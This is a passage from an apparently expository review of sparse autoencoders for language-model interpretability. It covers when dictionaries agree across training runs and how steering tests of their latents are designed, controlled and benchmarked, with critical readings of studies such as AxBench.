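The main theorem of Nelson and colleagues guarantees that both the atoms and the codes of two runs nearly match. Both runs must meet these conditions:

- The approximate restricted isometry property holds with δ below 1.
- For every atom, some two supports have only that atom in common. Any two atoms also appear in separate supports that don't overlap.
- The codes on each support vary in all k dimensions, with positive probability density over some region.
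- Activations have bounded length, and the reconstruction error is always below a small limit.
- Each code gives the best least-squares reconstruction possible with its support.

The proof uses the same geometric argument as the earlier uniqueness theorems. The atoms in each support span a k-dimensional subspace. If both runs reconstruct the same activations accurately, each subspace in one run must lie close to a subspace in the other. Two subspaces that intersect along a single atom in one run then correspond to two that intersect along a single atom in the other, so these atoms must nearly coincide. The differences in atoms and codes go to zero as the reconstruction error goes to zero with everything else fixed.

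With a maximum error of ε, the limit is easiest to see in the ideal case of δ = 0:

ε ≤ ζ/(24√k)

Here ζ measures how diverse the codes on a support are, and it can't be much above 1 for activations of length 1. So for k = 40, the error must be below about 0.007 even in the best case. The typical error of a TopK autoencoder on Pythia-160M is 0.4, about 60 times that limit. The theorem describes what would make runs agree, but it doesn't guarantee agreement for any of the language-model autoencoders in the paper.

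The conditions also apply to the learned codes, not the true features. An autoencoder that has absorbed "animal" into its "dog" atom need not activate the "animal" and "dog" latents together, so it can satisfy the condition on supports even though the true features violate it. Two runs could then learn the same wrong atom. Nelson and colleagues do not claim to recover a true dictionary.

They revised the proof after the paper was accepted. While translating it into Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, with help from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, they found that the original diversity condition was too weak. The proof needs k varied activations that share a support in the second autoencoder as well as the first. A conventional written proof shows that the new condition ensures this, but Lean hasn't checked that part because the Lean version starts from a later step. The computer check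 also showed that the final bounds don't need the least-squares condition or non-overlapping supports.

### Changing the autoencoder one part at a time

Nelson and colleagues next replaced TopK with AbsTopK, which allows negative latents, then added the penalty on R, and finally replaced the one-pass encoder with five steps of learned iterative thresholding. The synthetic data came from the random dictionaries described earlier, with 4,096 features.

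Support overlap is the number of latents that both runs use for an activation, divided by the number that either uses. If each run uses 40 latents and they have 32 in common, the overlap is 32/48, or 0.67.

| Version | Support overlap, synthetic | Matched cosine, synthetic | Support overlap, Pythia-160M | Matched cosine, Pythia-160M | Squared error, Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.113 | 0.606 | 0.398 | 0.813 | 0.166 |
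| AbsTopK | 0.487 | 0.935 | 0.631 | 0.873 | 0.177 |
| With penalty on R | 0.487 | 0.933 | 0.526 | 0.858 | 0.179 |
| With penalty and multi-step encoder | 0.997 | 0.999 | 0.375 | 0.797 | 0.148 |

The rise from 0.113 to 0.997 on synthetic data overstates how unstable TopK is. The true codes came from a normal distribution, so about half of the non-zero values were negative. Plain TopK can't output negative values, so it would need two opposite atoms for each feature, or 8,192 in total, but it had only 4,096. On data with non-negative codes, it would need only one atom per feature.

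The later gain from 0.487 to 0.997 is more convincing because both versions allow negative values. When Nelson and colleagues kept the AbsTopK dictionaries but found the codes with orthogonal matching pursuit, the overlap was already 0.914, so the atoms were good and the one-pass encoder was the main obstacle.

On Pythia-160M, AbsTopK raised the number of latents shared by two runs for a typical activation from about 23 to 31 of 40. The multi-step encoder lowered it to about 22 while giving the lowest reconstruction error. Nelson and colleagues attribute this drop to optimisation difficulties. The multi-step encoder may instead exploit accidental combinations of atoms, as matching pursuit did in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's synthetic data. That would also lower both reconstruction error and agreement between runs, so the experiment can't distinguish the two explanations.

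The penalty on R had mixed effects. On Pythia-160M, it raised the overlap from 0.398 to 0.472 when matching pursuit chose the codes, as the theory suggests it should, but lowered it when the encoder chose them. On the image model DINOv2, the encoder's overlap rose from 0.524 to 0.585. All four versions scored about 0.91 on sparse probing on Pythia-160M.

### An arbitrary decomposition or imperfect training

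Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activation space rather than a list of the features a model uses. As support, they note that many unmatched latents are easy to interpret. One run had a latent for abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Its description predicted its activity with 86.5% accuracy, but its partner in the other run had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with it and responded to something unrelated.

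This shows that a single run misses interpretable features, but not that the choice of features is arbitrary. A model could have a fixed set of features larger than any one dictionary, and each run would then learn a different part of it, as in Song and colleagues' test with 80 latents for 800 features.

Song et al. and Nelson et al. instead treat instability largely as a problem that better methods can reduce. The stability of ReLU autoencoders and the partial recovery of features from the synthetic plane support this view. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* tries to reduce instability with a penalty on the weights. But a constraint can increase agreement simply by fixing an arbitrary choice the same way in every run. A shared starting point does this, and an L1 penalty can do it by favoring the same absorbed atom each time. More agreement is evidence of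 better recovery only if there are separate reasons to think the constraint suits the features.

Both readings are probably right about some latents. About half of the TopK latents on GPT-2 reappeared in nearly every run, so they are not arbitrary in Paulo and Belrose's sense, although they could still be mixtures. For a concept that occupies a plane, such as the days of the week, one pair of atoms may be no more correct than another, so researchers would do better to compare planes. Limited dictionary size is a plausible reason that latents for rare spelling patterns vary between runs.

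Gerasimov and colleagues also tried to remove the instability by pooling the atoms of many autoencoders, removing near-duplicates, and initialising a new dictionary with the 16,384 atoms that reappeared most often. After brief further training, the new dictionary reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary autoencoder and had far fewer unstable latents. But during that training, some atoms moved from reproducible directions to less reproducible ones. The reconstruction loss therefore seems to favour some unstable atoms, even when training starts from stable ones.

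## How a steering test of a feature is run

An atom that reappears in every training run may still have no effect on the model's output, because dictionary learning uses only the activations. A steering test checks whether the atom has the effect expected from its label.

### One test from start to finish

Tan, He and colleagues (2026), in *SAEScientist-Bench*, describe a complete protocol, which they use to measure how well AI agents can find the latent for a given concept. One of their 20 concepts is Portuguese, at layer 9 of Gemma-2-9B-IT, a chat model with a public dictionary of 131,072 latents. A test for this concept takes six steps:

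1. Choose a latent. It should be active on Portuguese texts, but not on unrelated texts or on English texts about Portuguese.
2. Write down the predicted effect, here that the model will answer in Portuguese.
3. Set the strength on separate prompts. Tan and colleagues use five, and require that enough of the steered text stays readable.
4. Generate three answers to each test prompt: one with no intervention, one with the atom added, and one with a random direction of the same length added.
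5. Score the answers. The judge, GPT-4o, receives them without labels and rates from 0 to 4 how strongly each one expresses the concept. It also rates how well each answer follows the instruction, and flags broken text.
6. Compare the average ratings.

With T for the steered answers, T₀ for the unsteered ones and Tᵣ for those with a random direction, the score is

100 × max(0, (T − max(T₀, Tᵣ))/4)

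If the averages are 3, 0.2 and 0.6, the score is 60. Latents that human experts had chosen averaged about 58 across the 20 concepts, which corresponds to a gain of 2.3 rating points over the stronger control.

The second step is easy to skip. Steered text often has some theme, so a researcher who reads it before making a prediction can usually find a label that fits. The formula excludes the ratings for following instructions and the flags for broken text, which Tan and colleagues report separately. It also turns negative differences into zero, so a latent that suppresses its concept gets the same score as one that has no effect.

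### Adding, clamping and ablating

Tan and colleagues add the same multiple of the atom to every token's activation, whatever the latent's current value. This requires no encoder, but it assumes that a step along the atom means the same thing wherever the activation starts.

Clamping sets the latent to a chosen value α. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, give the usual procedure: compute the reconstruction error x − x̂, replace the latent's value z with α, decode the edited code, and add the error back. Because the decoder is linear, everything except the edited latent cancels out, and the new activation is

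x + (α − z)d

Clamping is therefore a form of adding in which the amount depends on the latent's current value. The table compares the three interventions for α = 10.

| Intervention | New activation | Change if the latent is at 0 | Change if the latent is at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding | x + αd | +10d | +10d |
| Clamping | x + (α − z)d | +10d | +7d |
| Ablating | x − zd | None | −3d |

Without the error term, the model would continue from the reconstruction instead of its own activation. The error can be large, so leaving it out could affect the output more than the latent does.

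Clamping relies on the encoder reading the latent correctly. When the "starts with S" latent stays off for "short" because of absorption, clamping adds the full amount, as if the feature were absent. *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, an account of steering a Llama model towards the Eiffel Tower, reports that clamping introduced the concept more effectively than adding, with no loss of fluency, though it notes that earlier findings on Gemma models favoured adding. The two methods differ only where the latent is already active, so clamping's advantage on Llama may come from tokens where the text is already about the tower and adding would overshoot.

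Ablation removes a latent's ordinary contribution to test whether the model relies on it. The latent's activation determines the size of the change, so nothing changes where the latent is inactive. But if another latent carries the same information, removing one may have little effect even though the model uses the feature.

Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, ablate a latent by running the model once from the full reconstruction and once from the reconstruction without that latent. Both runs lack the same error term, whereas comparing the second run with the original model would mix the latent's effect with that of the reconstruction error. On Gemma-2-2B, ablating one latent in different contexts seldom shifted the scores for the next token in a consistent direction. For example, a latent that helps the model copy a word from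 the prompt promotes different words in different prompts. A test on one or two prompts can therefore miss a real effect or make an effect specific to those prompts look general.

Subtracting a large multiple of the atom differs from ablating the latent. With α = −10, a latent at 3 goes to −7, but ReLU latents are never negative.

All three methods use the atom rather than the detector, because a good detector also contains components that cancel the effect of other features on its reading. In the earlier example with d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.6, 0.8), the detector for feature 1 was (1, −0.75), which equals 1.56d₁ − 0.94d₂. Adding it would strengthen feature 1 but also suppress feature 2 by more than half as much.

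### Choosing the strength

The same coefficient can be a large push in one model and a negligible one in another. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, measured the average length, or norm, of the activations they steered and chose coefficients to match:

| Model | Mean norm | Largest coefficient in the main tests | Share of the norm |
|---|---|---|---|
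| Qwen3-1.7B-Instruct | 1,577 | 1,000 | 63% |
| Gemma-2-2B-it | 772 | 400 | 52% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 35 | 10 | 29% |

A coefficient of 10 is a substantial push in Llama but only 0.6% of the activation norm in Qwen. If the atom is perpendicular to the activation, a push of half the norm lengthens the activation by 12% and turns it by 27 degrees. *The Eiffel Tower Llama* found that steering worked best at about half the typical activation norm, but the usable range was narrow and varied between prompts.

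The mean norm can be misleading. Qwen's average of 1,577 was measured on the prompts, but the tokens it generated averaged only about 840, so a push of 1,000 is larger than the typical activation during generation.

Researchers also express steering strength as a multiple of the latent's maximum value in ordinary text. This measures how far the latent exceeds its normal range, but not how far the activation moves. If a latent's maximum is 5 and activations have a norm of 100, clamping the latent at ten times its maximum moves the activation by about half its norm.

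Jørgensen and Hansen chose a separate strength for each latent from 20 values between 100 and 575. They chose the strength on some instructions and scored it on others, because luck would inflate the best of 20 scores if they reported it on the same answers. Their scores come from AxBench, a steering benchmark whose judge rates concept, instruction-following and fluency from 0 to 2. The total is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any rating is zero. A strength therefore can't score well if it fills the text with the concept but ruins instruction-following and fluency.

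### The first demonstrations

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studied a one-layer transformer. One of the 4,096 latents in its main dictionary responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens that activated the latent.

They tested its effect in three ways. First, they multiplied the atom by the weights between it and the output and found that the atom mostly promoted Arabic characters. This calculation is a good approximation in a one-layer model because little lies between the latent and the output. Second, they ablated the latent, which made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. The only tokens that became more likely were punctuation marks also used in other scripts. Finally, they gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10, clamped the latent at its largest observed value and found that the continuations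 matched the label.

Bricken and colleagues point out that the autoencoder had no information about these effects during training, so the effects are independent evidence that the latent matters to the model. The clamping test had a natural baseline because the model would normally continue the list of numbers. A similar latent also appeared in a second transformer with different starting weights, although that is evidence about reproducibility, not steering.

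Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, moved from this tiny model to Claude 3 Sonnet, which was then a commercial chatbot. They trained three autoencoders on its middle layer, the largest with about 34 million latents. To check the label of the Golden Gate Bridge latent, they had another model rate roughly 1,000 activating examples. Nearly all the strongly activating examples referred to the bridge, while weaker ones included other bridges and tourist attractions. When they clamped the latent at ten times its maximum activation, Sonnet began to identify itself as the bridge. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* describes the same effect to a general audience.

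This is good evidence that the direction can bring the bridge into the model's answers, but weaker evidence about what the latent does at its usual strength, because the clamp put it far outside its normal range. The evidence for detection came from about a thousand rated examples, while the steering result is an illustration. Showing that the label should be "Golden Gate Bridge" and not something broader would also take a comparison with related atoms, since one of the smaller dictionaries had a latent for popular tourist attractions that responded to the bridge too.

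Later in 2024, Durmus, Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic tested steering more systematically in a study of social bias. According to Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's summary, steering worked within a "sweet spot" of strengths, beyond which the model's abilities declined. It also had off-target effects, and the contexts that activated a latent did not reliably predict the effects of steering with it.

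### Controls

Each control addresses a different way in which a researcher could misread a steering result:

| Control | Error it excludes |
|---|---|
| Unsteered answers to the same prompts | Crediting the atom with something the model does anyway |
| Random directions of equal norm | Crediting the atom with an effect that any push of that size would have |
| Other atoms at the same strength | Treating an effect that many atoms share as specific to one |
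| The opposite sign | Mistaking general disruption for control of the concept |
| A range of strengths | Generalising from one setting that happened to work |
| Fluency | Counting repeated keywords as a successful answer |
| Unrelated tasks | Overlooking off-target effects |
| Judges who don't know the condition | Reading the expected concept into ambiguous text |

Random directions are not a sufficient control on their own. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen added three atoms together on Gemma, 58% of answers to practical questions broke down, compared with under 2% for random directions of the same total length. The model was evidently more sensitive to these atoms than to random directions, so an atom can beat the random control without having a specific effect.

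Their data also show why other atoms should be tested. They used six prompts, three of which asked for a recipe or practical instructions, and counted the answers that contained words such as "consciousness", "emotion" and "meaning". On Qwen, adding 500 units of an atom labelled "philosophy-of-mind" put none of these words into the practical answers. Adding the same amount of an atom labelled "humans creating art" put them into almost all of the answers, including the practical ones. A researcher who tested only the second atom might have called it the philosophy feature.

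Fluency is hard to measure. The study's standard detector flags very short answers, a word repeated at least six times in a row, and long runs of one character. It missed some sets of answers in which the model repeated whole phrases, which left the vocabulary only about a third as varied as normal. Measuring how predictable the text is to the unsteered model doesn't solve this, because repetitive text is easy to predict. By that measure, one latent that produced little except repeated words and commas scored better than another that produced a real change of style.

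O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues report a clear off-target effect in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs)*. Clamping a refusal latent made the model refuse more unsafe requests, but its scores on factual recall and reasoning fell as the clamp value rose. None of the benchmark answers contained a refusal, so refusals don't explain the lower scores. A test that counted only refusals would not have detected this decline.

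### One label at five strengths

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen used most of these controls to question the usual way of checking a label, which is to steer one latent at one strength. They asked three chat models 20 introspective questions, such as what fascinates them, and 20 practical ones. They ranked the latents by how much more active they were on introspective answers that used each model's characteristic vocabulary. They then steered with a single atom, with three atoms together, and with random directions, each at several strengths.

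Their main example on Qwen is a latent labelled "AI self-disclaimer", because it was most active on answers in which the model denied having thoughts or emotions. They steered it on eight questions about the model's identity, with 12 answers to each:

| Coefficient | −1,000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3% | 73% | 88% | 34% | 0% |
| Answers the standard detector flagged | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
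| Variety of vocabulary, relative to unsteered | 0.58 | 0.94 | 1 | 0.46 | 0.16 |

At +500, the model began to describe itself as deep in contemplation instead of producing frequent disclaimers, as it should have if the atom controlled them. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that the label describes an "activation regime" (what accompanies the latent at its ordinary strength) rather than a "causal axis" (what changes as one moves along the atom).

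The result shows that this label fails as a prediction, but several details weaken the broader conclusion. Only 12 of the 96 answers at +500 were free of heavy repetition. When other language models labelled the latent's most activating answers, they chose "introspective reflection" and did not mention disclaimers. The new label roughly predicts contemplative answers, so the original may have been a poor summary of the contexts. Steering did add the finding that the contemplative style spread to recipes and car repair.

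Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen consider a similar latent in Gemma the cleaner case. Subtracting 200 units of its atom reduced the share of answers with disclaimers from 97% to 61% and raised the share in which the model spoke as "we" from 6% to 100%. The text stayed fluent. The latent's label predicts the drop in disclaimers but not the "we". Since every answer used "we", the 61% that kept a disclaimer contained both, so in most answers the new voice appeared alongside the disclaimer instead of replacing it. The study didn't ablate the latent, so the "we" could come from pushing the latent below zero rather than from removing its usual contribution.

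It is unknown how often labels fail in this way. The researchers applied a rule fixed in advance to the 50 top-ranked Qwen latents, using 12,000 answers. The rule flagged one latent, which turned out to produce repeated words, and missed the disclaimer latent. They don't estimate the frequency because Qwen's text was already deteriorating at the steering strengths that changed its style.

The study's other two conditions tested whether latents that seem dispensable one at a time matter together. On Qwen, subtracting three atoms at once produced some answers that kept their format but had made-up codes in place of content, such as a tomato soup recipe with "Vc. 100+" as a quantity. The table compares this subtraction with other changes of about the same size.

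| Direction subtracted | Answers with invented codes |
|---|---|
| The three chosen atoms | 7 of 72 |
| Five other sets of three atoms | 0 of 360 |
| One of the chosen atoms, at about twice the coefficient | 1 of 90 |
| Random directions | 6 of 2,400 |

The choice of direction clearly matters here, but the evidence that three atoms have an effect that one can't produce is weaker, because the confidence intervals for 7 of 72 and 1 of 90 overlap slightly. On Llama, the only one of the three models with an autoencoder trained on the chat version itself, subtracting one atom at matched strength reduced vocabulary variety as much as subtracting three.

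## How well dictionary features steer language models

The disclaimer latent in Qwen is a single case. To measure how often labels fail, researchers need to test hundreds of latents under the same scoring rule and compare them with other steering methods.

### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, January 2025) is such a benchmark. It tested steering methods on the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 500 concepts for each model and layer. The concepts came from the automatic labels of Gemma Scope latents, so each concept had a latent that was supposed to represent it. Each method had to work the concept into answers to ordinary instructions. The score is the harmonic mean described earlier, with a maximum of 2.

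The table gives the scores for Gemma-2-9B.

| Method | How it introduces the concept | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | A written instruction | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | Trained edits to the activations | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| LoRA | Trained additions to the weights | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | One trained direction | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference-in-means | Average activation with the concept minus the average without it | 0.322 | 0.158 |
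| Sparse autoencoder | The atom of the latent with that label | 0.191 | 0.140 |

A method would average 0.19 if one answer in eight scored 1.5 and the rest scored zero. The autoencoder came last even though the concepts were taken from its own labels. It also did poorly on the benchmark's other task, detecting whether a text contains a concept. Wu and colleagues also tried using labelled examples to choose the latent that best detected each concept, but steering with that latent worked no better (0.186 and 0.143).

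Prompting has an advantage because developers train chat models to follow instructions. Difference-in-means and ReFT-r1 are fairer comparisons, since they also add one direction per concept. But both use labelled examples, while the standard autoencoder method relies only on a label written by a language model. A low score for the autoencoder could therefore result from the label as easily as from the atom.

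### Latents that detect and latents that produce

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argue in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that Wu and colleagues steered with the wrong latents. Automatic labels describe the text that activates a latent, but steering with a latent that activates on a concept may not make the model express that concept.

To separate the two roles, they multiply each latent's atom by the model's output weights, after the final normalisation, and list the 20 tokens it promotes most. (Bricken and colleagues used a similar calculation for the Arabic latent.) The input score is the share of the latent's most activating tokens that are on this list.

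The output score measures what happens when the latent is amplified. Arad and colleagues run the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and find the token from the list that the model ranks highest. If this token has rank r and probability p in a vocabulary of V tokens, they compute

P = (1 − r/V)p

The output score is P with the latent strongly amplified minus P without the intervention. Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so the rank hardly matters for any token near the top, and the score is close to the rise in probability.

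Two latents from Gemma-2-2B illustrate the difference. A layer-8 latent for the word "primary" has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. Steering with it at moderate strength had no visible effect on a story about a woman, and at high strength the model repeated "school". A layer-22 latent for "hair" has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it at its best strength turned the story into one about a girl whose hair was a mess.

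The "primary" latent does affect the output. The model continued as if the previous word had been "primary", and "school" is a likely next word. The latent's atom may be an accurate direction for "the current word is primary" and still fail any test that looks for "primary" in the output.

Arad and colleagues sampled 100 latents from every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. In the first half of each model, latents tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. The pattern reversed in the last third, and both scores were low in the layers between. Few latents scored highly on both.

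Removing latents with an output score below 0.01, about 60% of the sample, led to steered texts with more tokens from the latents' lists. Removing the same number at random made no clear difference. But this test is nearly circular, because the output score and the measure of success both depend on the same 20 tokens. AxBench is a better test because its judge checks for the labelled concept instead.

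| Minimum output score | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| 0.0001 | 0.325 | 0.401 |
| 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement by comparing their scores under the strictest filter with Wu and colleagues' published scores. Their own unfiltered scores were already much higher than Wu and colleagues', and the filter raised them by 86% at layer 20 and by 21% at layer 31. The rest of the improvement must come from something else, perhaps the way they applied the atoms.

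The filter also restricts the averages to concepts whose latents passed, whereas the published scores for LoRA and the other methods cover all 500 concepts. Filtering is reasonable for testing whether some latents steer well, but it doesn't help someone who needs a particular concept whose latent was rejected.

### The 2026 reply to AxBench

Jørgensen and Hansen, whose procedure for choosing steering strengths appears in the previous section, replied to AxBench in May 2026. They kept the public Gemma Scope autoencoders for Gemma-2-9B but changed the labels, the choice of latents, the sparsity and the strengths.

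Jørgensen and Hansen took their labels from users of Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, who tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". They computed the share of tokens in each post on which a latent was active, and predicted the tag when that share exceeded a threshold. They scored each pair of latent and tag with a version of F1 that penalises false positives more heavily, by a factor of about ten for a tag on 1% of posts. They dropped rare tags and latents with a low output score, then kept the 50 best pairs from each of 11 sites.

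They also used sparser autoencoders, with an L0 of about 10. They say that AxBench used one steering strength for all latents, while they chose one for each. This difference may be smaller than they suggest, because Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, describe AxBench as choosing a strength for each concept.

With these changes, steering on several of the sites matched AxBench's LoRA score of about 0.6, roughly three to four times the original autoencoder scores. Prompting still scored higher overall, but steering almost matched it on the concept rating alone. The results held at layer 17, which Jørgensen and Hansen had not used for any tuning, but they couldn't steer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct well with the same method.

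The LoRA score and the new steering scores aren't directly comparable, because the LoRA score comes from AxBench's original concepts, while the new scores come from broad topics for which the dictionary was known to have a good detector. When Jørgensen and Hansen reran prompting on the new topics, its score rose too, which suggests that the topics were easier. LoRA might also have improved, but they didn't rerun it. The result therefore shows that a dictionary can contain latents that steer about as well as LoRA does on average, but not that an autoencoder would match LoRA on concepts chosen in advance.

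Jørgensen and Hansen also steered with randomly chosen latents and with their selected ones, using the original automatic labels for both. The selected latents did better, so new labels can't account for the whole improvement.

Dropping the output-score filter made only a modest difference, which is surprising given Arad and colleagues' results. The tag-matching step may have already removed latents like "primary", because a latent has to be active across much of a post to match a topic, and a latent that responds to one word seldom is. Using denser autoencoders also made little difference, so the lower L0 probably wasn't important.

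The judge also caused some of the low scores. When steered with an "ornithology" latent, the model described Walt Disney as a plain bird who grew up alongside finches and sparrows, but the judge gave the answer zero for the concept. In a small trial, Danish students rated some answers more generously than the judge did, but there was no clear bias towards one steering method.

Other zero scores were fair. When asked for places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, the model steered towards "China" recommended the Forbidden City, which got full marks for the concept and zero for following the instruction. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering "controlled damage" to the model and consider it more useful for checking labels than for controlling a product.

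### Whether more interpretable dictionaries steer better

All these studies used existing dictionaries. Wang and colleagues trained new ones to test whether more interpretable dictionaries steer better. They trained 90 autoencoders with about 16,000 latents each on Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-3B, using five architectures and six sparsity levels, with L0 from about 50 to 820. For each autoencoder, they computed an auto-interpretability score from 1,000 latents and an AxBench-style steering score from 100.

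Kendall's τ measures how well the two rankings agree. Without ties, it is the share of autoencoder pairs in which the more interpretable one also steers better, minus the share in which it steers worse. Here τ was 0.298, so the more interpretable autoencoder steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

Sparsity may explain part of this weak relationship. Within groups of autoencoders with similar L0, the average τ fell to 0.17, with a confidence interval that included zero. τ was 0.54 in the sparsest group and slightly negative in the two densest, although each group had only 15 autoencoders.

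A weak relationship is what one would expect, because the interpretability score doesn't involve the atoms, as Chanin's shuffling control showed.

Wang and colleagues then ranked and selected latents by how much amplifying each one changed −log p, where p is the probability of the model's most likely next token. Lowering p from 0.5 to 0.25, for example, raises −log p by 0.69. Increases and decreases counted equally. Unlike the output score, this measure doesn't depend on which tokens become more likely.

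| Latents used | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sampled latents | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Selected by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Selected by change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

The table implies that the new measure improves steering by an average of about 30% over the output score. The abstract gives the improvement as 52.52%, but that figure is the average difference, in percentage points, between the two methods' gains over no selection. The output score did better than the new measure for three of the 15 combinations of model and architecture.

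Even 30% may be too high. Wang and colleagues divided the ranked latents into tiers, measured how well subsets of them steered, and kept the best subset for each autoencoder. Choosing the best of several scores favours those that are high by chance, unless a separate test confirms the choice.

After selection, τ between interpretability and steering fell to 0.082, which is indistinguishable from zero. Wang and colleagues conclude that the gap between interpretability and usefulness widens among the latents that steer best. The analysis doesn't establish this, because the interpretability score still describes the whole autoencoder, while the new steering score describes a few selected latents. Showing that interpretable latents are no better for steering would require comparing the two scores latent by latent. The confidence intervals before and after selection also overlap (0.16 to 0.42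 and −0.06 to 0.22).

### Whether more stable dictionaries steer better

Stability across training runs is another possible measure of quality, and it is closer to identifiability. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, a 2026 workshop paper, Jedryszek and Crook added an L2 penalty to the training loss:

λ(‖W‖² + ‖D‖²)

Here ‖W‖² and ‖D‖² are the sums of the squared encoder and decoder weights. Every atom also had a fixed length of 1, so the decoder term was constant and the penalty acted only on the encoder weights. A latent that contributes little to the reconstruction then shrinks towards zero.

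They first trained autoencoders with 1,568 latents on images of handwritten digits. With tied initialisation and unit-length atoms, the penalty raised the share of latents that matched across runs from 1.7% to 22.5%. Without those two choices, it raised the share only from zero to 2.9%. These figures use Paulo and Belrose's strict rule and count only live latents, meaning those whose detector and atom have a cosine similarity above 0.1.

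The main experiment used TopK autoencoders on Pythia-70M, whose activations have 512 dimensions. Jedryszek and Crook ran the steering test at k = 40. They drew 300 live latents from each dictionary and had a language model write an explanation for each. They then steered with each explained latent on three prompts, adding 5 units of its atom to the activations. A judge, GPT-5.1, compared the steered and unsteered text on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 meant no difference in how the text related to the concept. Scores of 4 and 5 counted as successes.

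| | No penalty | L2 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Live latents, out of 16,384 | 16,384 | 1,699 |
| Live latents shared across runs | Under 2% | About 35% |
| Sampled latents with a valid explanation | 300 of 300 | 185 of 300 |
| Successes among explained latents | 57 of 900 (6.3%) | 72 of 555 (13.0%) |
| Successes if unexplained latents count as failures | 57 of 900 (6.3%) | 72 of 900 (8.0%) |

Stability rose from 2% to 35%, but the penalised dictionary has only 1,699 live latents, about a tenth of the other dictionary's 16,384. The number of shared latents therefore rose from about 330 to about 600. This is about a twofold rise or somewhat more, a much smaller increase than the one in percentages.

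The unpenalised dictionary is also a weak baseline. Its atoms had an average cosine similarity of at most 0.32 with their nearest counterparts in another run, compared with about 0.18 for random atoms. Its share of under 2% is far below the 42% that Paulo and Belrose found on Pythia-160M with a dictionary twice as large.

Steering success doubles only when the comparison excludes the 115 penalised latents that had no valid explanation. Excluding them makes sense for someone who plans to steer only with labelled latents. For someone who picks any live latent, the success rate is 8.0% compared with 6.3%, and chance alone would produce a gap of that size about one time in six. Jedryszek and Crook report the missing explanations and say that the improvement applies only to explained latents.

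It is also unclear how many of the successes were caused by steering, because the paper reports no control with random directions. The model sampled its text at random, so two answers to the same prompt would differ somewhat even without steering, and the judge could have rated some of those differences as a 4. If that happened in 5% of cases, most of the 6.3% would be noise and the penalty's true effect would be much larger than a doubling.

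The most important missing control is an unpenalised dictionary with about 1,700 latents. Paulo and Belrose found that smaller dictionaries agree more across runs, and Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the penalty's benefit comes from reducing the number of latents. At k = 40, the penalty barely changed the average absolute cosine between live atoms, which was 0.042 with it and 0.043 without it. Jedryszek and Crook had expected the penalty to make the atoms more nearly orthogonal, which would have reduced off-target effects.

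The penalty raised the rank correlation between a latent's interpretability score and its steering success, but only from 0.06 to 0.14. Comparing shared and unshared latents within one dictionary would test more directly whether stable features steer better, because it would hold dictionary size and training constant.

### Choosing latents from their predicted effect

The selection methods above score one latent at a time. In *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, Morise (2026) instead chooses a combination of latents based on how often each one is active in different collections of text.

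Suppose a latent is active in half of the target texts and a tenth of the comparison texts. Knowing whether it is active in a text then gives about 0.15 bits of information, out of a possible 1, about which collection the text came from. This quantity is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two activity rates, and it is zero when the rates are equal. Its sum over all latents measures how far apart the two collections are.

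To reduce this total, Morise builds a direction one atom at a time, each time adding the atom that lowers the total most. Each atom changes the readings of many detectors, so Morise estimates its effect on every latent's activity rate. It excludes atoms that would move these rates too far from those of ordinary text. The estimate uses only the autoencoder's weights and activity rates, so it doesn't account for what the model's later layers do with the change.

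In the main test, the model asked a question about a topic, and steering had to control which of seven kinds it was, such as a question about causes or alternatives. At layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B, with 100 latents, an average of 95% of questions were of the intended kind, compared with 88% for an existing method that selects latents by how much their activity differs between collections, and 82% for prompting. Questions about scope lowered prompting's average, because it succeeded on only 26% of them.

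These results are much better than any on AxBench, but the task is easier because it has only seven possible targets. Each steering direction also drew on at least 10,000 example texts. Morise reports the best result over 17 strengths and two settings of the limit, apparently on the same prompts used to choose the strength and setting. The question test doesn't include difference-in-means on the raw activations, so it can't show whether the dictionary was needed.

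A second experiment steered a model towards harmless answers to prompts designed to get around its safety training. Of the ten most influential latents in the simpler version of the method, only four were active on text obviously related to safety or refusal. The other six were active on phrases such as "It's important" and "Thank you for sharing". Someone choosing latents by label would probably not have picked these six.

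### What poor steering can mean

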